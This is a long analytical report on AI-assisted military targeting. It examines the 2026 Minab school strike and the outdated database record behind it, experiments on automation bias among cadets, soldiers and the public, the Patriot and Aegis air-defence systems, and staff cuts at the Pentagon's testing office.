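*בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל* (פיאלקוב, 2026) reported that an outside inquiry for Microsoft had ended by June 2026. *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026) reported that the company announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns. The reporting channels may prove more useful than the checks, because Microsoft does not read its customers' files in such reviews, but its engineers had worked with Unit 8200 almost daily, and some of them were well placed to guess what the recordings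 were.

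## The Minab school strike: old data, a fast system and checks that were not made

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American. US records still described the building as a military site, and people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry have said that Maven recommended it for attack. The Americans who planned the strike apparently did not know the record was wrong, unlike the Israeli officers in Gaza who reportedly knew how often their list was wrong and used it anyway. But an American analyst had noticed the error in the school's record seven years earlier.

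### From naval base to school to target

The school stood in the same walled compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the building once belonged to the base but had been a school, with its own fence, for more than a decade. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others were local. Much of this was easy to find out. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

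A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the staff who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

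The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it, along with a more automated replacement called MARS that is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in the mid-2010s some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab record was therefore probably one of many that were outdated, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many.

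The planners' images were reportedly seven years old, but newer ones might not have helped. If the building had been a school for more than a decade, an image from 2019 would already have shown the new walls. The problem was the outdated label, since someone looking at a photo labelled as a naval base has little reason to question an extra wall. To notice the mistake, an analyst needed either a much older image for comparison or a source independent of the database.

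Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance. It was probably on a list that the United States has built over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The reviewers also had more to look at than usual. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war.

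Target vetting is optional under US doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it's not publicly known whether the review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on that first day, and US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. The 1,000 were only suggestions, so the figure does not show how many attacks took place that day. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, found that the opening days involved more sites than the start of any recent American or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza.

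Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of children were probably in the school when staff heard the news and began phoning parents to collect them. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father who lived nearby picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift, but they said their father was on his way. About ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

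Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring base. Iranian officials and the later UN inquiry counted two missiles, a legal analysis in Just Security describes three strikes, and the Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school. A direct hit suggests that the weapons went where planners had sent them, so the mistake was probably in the choice of target, not in the missile. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired from distant ships, so no pilot was overhead who might have seen children waiting at the gate and called off the attack.

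### How many people died

Published death counts range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian officials gave their figure in March (Reuters, 2026), and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives a later count from Minab's prosecutor. Airwars spent months identifying the dead by name. Two of the higher figures come from *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

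| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | 168 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| Airwars | 157 named, up to 168 in total | 123 |
| Turse | At least 175 | No figure |
| Klare | More than 170 | "Mostly students" |

The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on the names of the dead. It includes 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. The Iranian officials' figure of 168 children is therefore too high, but 168 could be the total number of deaths.

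Accounts of the UN inquiry's figures also differ slightly. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the UN mission gave a toll of 157 dead, including 123 children. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) puts the mission's toll at at least 156, including 120 children. The first figures match those from Airwars and the second match the prosecutor's, so the mission probably cited both.

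### What the inquiries found

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security describes a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door on the same day, and fragments from the school that weapons experts judged consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump said early in the summer that he didn't think it was "us", because "there were missiles flying all over the place". A stray missile is a poor explanation for precise hits on a school and a dozen structures beside it, though it could have hit one building.

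The Human Rights Council appointed the UN inquiry, a panel of independent experts, to investigate abuses in Iran. In September the panel reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The panel called the attack indiscriminate and found no evidence that the school was in military use. It also described the school as clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

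Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and were "acting recklessly as regards the possibility that this would happen", which is a stronger charge than carelessness. This finding and the official's statement that target developers did not know about the school could both be true if staff knew that many records were old but not that this one was wrong. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike lists of protected sites were out of date. But his account doesn't show that the planners of this strike had the problem in mind.

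Reuters also reports the panel's finding that the Americans had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. Other accounts describe a fixed target from an old list. These accounts could both be true if the compound was already on the list and the report about the commander led planners to move it up to the first day. In that case, the recent report may have made the old information about the buildings seem more current than it was.

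The Pentagon's own inquiry has taken much longer to reach the public. By early March, US investigators already believed that American forces were probably responsible. Just Security summarises their preliminary finding as an error caused by outdated DIA target coding, which records what kind of site a target is. The Pentagon then raised the inquiry to a higher level, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, the military also delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike. By the summer, most of the investigating was done and Central Command was reviewing the findings on its own attack.

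Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth on 13 October for the inquiry's status and a publication date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after November's midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, almost eight months after the strike. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in under a month.

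### What Maven did

The first accounts mostly blamed people rather than software. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a common human mistake, not new technology, had probably caused the error. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos. Albergotti added that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that AI was unlikely to make this kind of mistake.

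Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for Maven. As EconoTimes relays it, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. The system had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which is consistent with the Pentagon's general statements about Maven.

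These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a site can be on a list for 15 years before software ranks it near the top for a particular morning. On that reading, people failed to correct the label and Maven turned the old record into a current recommendation. "Recommended" could also mean that the software combined the record with images and other data and assessed the site independently, which would be a more serious failure. If Maven's supporters are right that the system tags every piece of data, investigators could probably tell which of these happened.

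Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than the earlier ones on whether the software contributed at all. They had taken part in the review and spoke after months of work, while some of the March sources were familiar only with aspects of the campaign. But Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and officials whose colleagues approved a bad target may find it convenient to blame a program. If Bloomberg is right, Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake overrated the software in use, because Maven handled the wrong record and passed it on. A program designed to look for schools might well have found this one.

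Claude's part is even less clear. The Decoder describes Claude as embedded in Maven when the system suggested the first day's targets. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Nothing in the public record connects Claude to the Minab file.

Palantir has a strong case that the military is responsible for the wrong label, which was in the military's own database, but a weaker case that the military is responsible for how the software used it. It isn't public what the screen showed. If it showed the compound as a recommended target without the date of the evidence, a user could easily have taken a file from 2019 for a current one. That would be a design fault, for which the supplier and the office that approves its work would be responsible.

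### Would the strike have happened anyway?

Of the likely causes, the wrong label most clearly made a difference. Without it, the strike on the school would almost certainly not have happened. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the building from the target list if they had identified it as a school. The base would have remained a target, and explosions next door might still have killed some pupils, but planners wouldn't have aimed a missile at the classrooms.

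Vetting could have prevented the strike, but only if it used sources other than the database. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had come to rely on several intelligence sources, teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation before approval that a target was military. Suppose three people check a target and each catches a wrong label 80 percent of the time. If they use different sources, they will all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if all three open the same record, they will all see the same wrong label, in this case a naval base. The building had already passed several reviews and would probably have passed another of the same kind, whereas an internet search might have revealed the mistake in a minute.

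Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely fill targeting posts in 2017. So even if Central Command ordered full vetting, it may not have had enough experienced people to do it well.

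Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg, which linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Their job includes checking whether civilians use a building, so an assessment of this compound would probably have found the school. It is much less certain that they would have reached it in time among thousands of others. The cuts also stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, but the lists were already out of date when Bryant worked at the office, and analysts had failed to share the 2019 note under earlier administrations. A former official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the Trump administration's changes. This overstates a reasonable point, because the error predated the changes, although they removed a good chance of catching it.

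A slower campaign would not in itself have corrected the record, which had been wrong for years even though there was time to fix it. But speed does seem to have limited how much checking was possible in the final two days. If each of 1,000 targets needed half an hour, 50 analysts could check them all in one ten-hour day. If every target contained a dozen buildings, as this one did, and each building had to be checked separately, the same work would take them about 12 days. That is far too long for a final review, but manageable for a list that staff had been developing for years. The United States also helped to choose when the war began and how many sites to hit at once, so much of the hurry was its own decision.

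Timing affected the death toll in another way. Iran closed its schools within about half an hour of the first bombs on Tehran. If planners had put the Minab base on the second day's list, the missiles would very probably have destroyed an empty school. Nobody would have planned such a delay as a precaution, but striking so many targets in the first hours of a surprise attack puts civilians at greater risk because they have not had time to go home.

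Trust in Maven is the hardest cause to judge. Doubting its recommendation would have helped only if staff had then checked a source other than the official database, which gave the site the same label. Without Maven, the site would still have been on Central Command's list, and staff working by hand could have struck it too. They might have taken longer, though, and people who assemble a file over several hours have more chances to notice something odd than people who receive a finished list in minutes. So Maven was not necessary for the strike, but it probably made the strike more likely, and more likely to happen on the first day.

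### More AI to check the records

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, describes software that reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts decide whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Staff now draw on more public information about civilian activity and must follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

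There is a good case for automating these checks. The evidence about the school was public and simple, but people missed it because they had too many files and too few of them looked outside their own database. Software can compare every entry on a target list with maps and business directories overnight, and repeat the check the following week. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automated comparison with a service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. It would also be odd to give staff powerful software for finding targets but leave them to look for schools by hand.

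Suppose a list has 5,000 records, 50 of which describe buildings that have become schools or clinics. Software flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other records, or about 250. If each flag takes an hour to check, eight people could check them all in a week and take 45 civilian buildings off the list. That would be a large gain for very little work, even though most of the flags would be false alarms.

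The danger is that staff may now treat the five buildings without a flag as safe to strike, because a system that looks for schools did not find one there. This would be automation bias, and it is close to what Bloomberg's sources described at Central Command. In March, before Bloomberg's report, Shanahan warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". The new check could repeat this problem if commanders use it to justify looking at fewer files.

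Even so, adding the software would do more harm than good only if human checking dropped sharply or the software were much worse than in this example. If people working without it would have caught 30 of the 50 buildings, they would have missed 20, while the software alone would miss five. People and software together would do best, provided that people keep examining records the software has not flagged.

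The software also depends on the quality of its sources. A village clinic may not appear on any map, and Iran could register a missile depot as a school once it knows that American software consults business directories. Analysts would then discount such listings, including true ones.

Maven's most worrying limit is that it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst may see a flag, confirm that a building is a school and drop it from today's list. Unless someone also changes the official record, the next staff to use it will again find the building listed as a naval base, much as Central Command did after the 2019 note. Connecting the databases and finishing MARS would help more here than a better model. The rule that people decide on every strike, which Pentagon officials stress, was already in force in February.

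The Pentagon could fairly easily test the new checks by loading the data as they stood on 27 February into the revised system and seeing whether it flags the school. Passing would prove little, because the developers knew about Minab when they made the changes. A better trial would compare analysts with and without the tool on several hundred buildings whose present use is known, including some recently converted. There is no public sign that anyone has done this.

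An expiry date on target records would also help, with or without AI. The system could block a strike request for a fixed building unless a named analyst had confirmed the building's use in the past 90 days, using a source outside the target database. A record that nobody had updated since 2019 would not have qualified. Commanders would need exceptions for emergencies, and would probably have to accept a shorter target list on the first day of a war.

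## What tests show about people who approve a machine's recommendations

People involved in the Minab inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Experiments can show how common such trust is, because the experimenter knows when the machine is wrong. In experiments so far, participants mostly stuck to their own judgement when they could look at the evidence, but many gave it up when they were unsure and had nothing to check. The main weakness of this research is that participants typically made about a dozen decisions, while an analyst in a war may make hundreds.

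### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their own answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

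In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences.

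Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets played 2,360 rounds, of which 44 percent had AI advice and half were easy, so there were about 520 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

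Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was a person or an AI. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible, but it depends on the information about testing being reliable. An officer who hears that Maven is "proven", as a NATO official put it, may trust it more without ever seeing an error rate.

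The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but in the statistical analysis this knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice. West Point's selective admissions or its general training could explain the difference equally well. The cadets were also volunteers, and 45 percent of those invited took part. Horowitz told Defense One that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

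### A little experience with AI

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults and scored their background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. This rose to 25 percent for people in the middle and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people in the middle know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

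If this is right, GenAI.mil may have made the Pentagon's staff trust AI more, because it gave more than a million people some experience with AI but gave few of them formal training. But the evidence is modest. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measured reliance on AI rather than mistakes. The sample also included few experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. And someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year has probably seen it make things up, which few people had in 2022.

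The same study offers some evidence about time pressure. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in harder rounds, which had less time or a hidden feature. The effect is small, but the difference in time was only three seconds.

### When there is nothing to check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could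 kill children.

When a robot disagreed with their identification, participants reversed it 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online one with 423. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 percent. Participants abandoned many correct judgements because of advice that was random. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants still reversed their answers about 65 percent of the time when a plain machine displayed its advice in a text box.

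Participants who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with, and in the online experiment people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been better, switching when unsure would have been reasonable. Their mistake was to believe it was better without evidence, even though it had told them it could be wrong. Participants were also more reluctant to reverse an answer when they had first identified civilians, so they did not treat killing and holding fire as equivalent.

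These participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military identification. But it resembles the Minab case in one way. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory, whereas the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide. A reviewer who opens the same outdated database as the software is in a similar position to Holbrook's participants, because nothing on the screen contradicts the recommendation.

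### Soldiers who discounted the machine

The largest experimental study with military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information eliminated the gap.

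This study is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to computers, but weaker evidence that they check recommendations well. Someone can trust software less than a human analyst and still approve too many bad targets from both. The extra detail made participants more willing to rely on the software, but this is an improvement only if they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

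The result seems hard to reconcile with the account of the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, but both could be accurate. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But the officer described working through dozens of names a day after his superiors had approved reliance on the list. The experiment measured how people judge a strike when nobody has told them to trust the software and they have no queue to work through. An officer who personally distrusts a machine may still approve its list if ordered to.

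An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions that reward throughput can narrow a commander's choices before the commander sees them. None of these experiments tested this claim, because the experimenters decided what every participant would see.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment in Australia in which AI labels made no detectable difference. In 2024 they showed 81 trainee officers short video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and asked them to shoot only if they identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those from image-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. They warned participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong.

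With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also isn't entirely reassuring, because in one set of clips the trainees made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, and those mistakes meant shooting someone who posed no threat. A correct label might have prevented some of these errors if the trainees had paid attention to it, so people can also kill civilians by ignoring a machine.

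Senior officers also say they want limits on AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical systems for strategic decisions. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey recorded opinions in a classroom setting and did not test how carefully officers check a recommendation during a war.

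### What a dozen decisions cannot show

None of these tests lasted long enough for approval to become a habit. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This supports the worry that reviewers will check less carefully as models improve.

Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives an extreme example from medicine. A radiation-therapy machine often stopped with unexplained error messages, and operators had to press a key to continue. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing the key dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it repeatedly and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses.

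Professional expertise does not reliably prevent such mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. It also describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits. So people may also come to rely on a tool less over time, and ten rounds with a new tool aren't enough to predict whether they will rely on it more or less.

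In the American experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. Maven's analysts usually see a yellow box first and then decide whether to accept it, which probably makes it harder for them to form an independent view. But the Australian trainees also saw labels from the start and apparently ignored them.

The tests also used simple outputs, such as "enemy", "friend" or a proposed strike. No test asked participants to check a language model's summary of hundreds of reports, which is part of the work on Maven. Such a summary is harder to verify than a label, so people may do worse at checking it than the results from the aircraft task suggest.

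### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers track and classify incoming objects. In automatic mode, it fires at threats unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of its 11 launches brought down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. They killed both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

Britain's official inquiry found that the Patriot system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's electronic identification had also failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as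 its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also concluded that Army crews used Patriot in a largely automatic way and had learned to trust its software. This approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when hesitation can kill the people the battery is defending, but it was poorly suited to Iraq, where there were many friendly aircraft and comparatively few enemy missiles.

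Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was hit, while the British inquiry described a crew that decided to fire. In either case, a person could have prevented the launch. The Army then introduced measures to put people firmly in control, but a battery still shot down the F-18. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, later led the effort to make crews more vigilant. He warned in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

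The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships, but commanders set rules in advance for what it could engage automatically, and crews normally kept the decision to fire. Automatic operation was much more routine for Patriot crews. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the two systems and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can make automation bias more or less likely even when the technology is similar.

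Human control did not make Aegis safe, though. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A crew trained only to doubt the machine might make the same mistake. Crews need to practise on some cases where the machine is wrong and others where they are wrong, and to learn afterwards which was which.

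### An illustration: 1,000 targets in a day

Suppose software at a hypothetical headquarters proposes 1,000 targets a day, and 1 percent of them rest on outdated records, such as a database entry that still lists a school as a barracks. Twenty reviewers work ten hours each, or 12,000 minutes in total. The headquarters then buys a system that proposes 5,000 targets a day but keeps the same staff.

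| | Original system | Faster system |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Review time per target | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Targets resting on stale records | 10 | 50 |
| Stale targets approved if reviewers catch 90% | 1 | 5 |
| Stale targets approved if reviewers catch 50% | 5 | 25 |

If reviewers catch 90 percent of stale targets when they have 12 minutes but only 50 percent when they have 2.4, working five times as fast raises the number of stale targets they approve each day from one to 25. Even if they still caught 90 percent at the faster pace, they would approve five a day, because they would see five times as many.

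The headquarters could keep the original 12 minutes by hiring 80 more reviewers or by limiting the list to 1,000. It could also improve the records, but with a 90 percent catch rate it would need to cut the share of stale ones from 1 percent to 0.2 percent to get back to one mistake a day. Software that shows when someone last confirmed a building's use might let a reviewer do 12 minutes' work in two without lowering the catch rate. This would need testing, and the experiments above did not measure how often people catch stale records.

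### Can human approval keep up?

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that human approval will break down in a fast, intense war. As sensors and autonomous weapons multiply, decisions will arrive faster than people can make them, and staff will improvise. They may bundle many small decisions into one approval, accept recommendations without the required checks, or change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. A commander who approves a package of 40 strikes, for example, may know very little about any one of them.

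They compare this to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two workers can't wrap chocolates as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them. The workers hide the extras in their clothes and mouths. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through and orders the belt sped up. The comparison fits a headquarters that counts approved targets but not errors, because its figures look best when reviewers stop checking.

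Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to make lethal decisions without people are probably inevitable, and that keeping people in every decision may do more harm than good. Their argument is strong for missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace and a late decision can be useless. It is much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for 15 years, because commanders choose how many such buildings to strike in a morning and can slow the pace.

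Evidence that hurried reviewers miss errors is not enough to justify removing them. If a hurried reviewer catches half of the stale records, removing the reviewer lets that half through too. This would be worthwhile only if the reviewer's delays and mistaken vetoes did more harm than the extra stale records, which depends on the task.

Slow review can also limit how much a military destroys. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or process every lawful target. If software removes that limit, destruction could increase greatly even when staff keep up with the machine and every approval is correct.

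Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people with good character, trained judgement and a basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly even if they don't fully understand it. A person may notice a reason the designers never considered for not attacking a lawful target. The most practical part of their argument is that judgement is a finite resource, which implies that commanders should ration it, for instance by allowing far more time to assess a building with unknown occupants than an isolated radar. Their appeal to intuition is harder to rely on, since Holbrook's participants also had intuitions and abandoned them when a machine giving random answers disagreed.

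*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a matter of organisation first and interface design second. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, and their careers must not suffer if doing so makes them miss a quota. They also need to see how confident the system is and what its recommendation rests on, and to train on cases where it is known to be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only on request. A similar approach reduced overreliance in a healthy meal planning experiment, but nobody knows how well it would work in a targeting cell.

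These measures take time and staff, so a headquarters that has to process five times as many targets with the same people will drop them. But it can find out how many targets its reviewers can check properly. During an exercise, it could add a few deliberately outdated records to each day's list and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do much the same when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. If the reviewers catch nine in ten at 1,000 targets a day but only five in ten at 2,000, the commander should either stop at 1,000 or find more reviewers.

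## Testing, civilian protection and the law: the checks on military AI and who answers for errors

A commander who wants to strike more targets has little reason to run a test that might show the staff should be handling fewer, so someone outside the unit needs the power to require one. In the United States, this work falls to the Pentagon's testing office, its civilian-protection staff, military lawyers, inspectors, auditors and Congress. Since early 2025, the Pentagon has cut the testing office's civilian posts by about half and the civilian-protection staff by about nine-tenths. Most of the remaining rules concern weapons, and it is unclear how far they apply to software that only recommends a target.

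### The testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a small Pentagon office that oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports the results to Congress. The armed services carry out the trials, but the director must approve the plans.

The office has most power over physical weapons, because by law a major programme cannot move to full production until it has completed these trials. Software has no production stage to delay, and every combatant command was using Maven before it became a program of record.

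In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times (2025) reported. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the civilian posts before and after the order.

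| Division | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, but GAO's figures show the office was down 59 at its lowest point and 44 by January 2026. By then it had restored nearly all its cyber posts, which probably matter most for software, but only one of the 15 it had lost in land warfare. Hegseth's order also took away the office's power to hire contractors, who had long supplied expertise its own staff lacked, according to POGO, a Washington watchdog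 group. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Pentagon ended all work done for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025, a drop that had several causes. Despite the drop, there are almost four programmes for each civilian post, up from three. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

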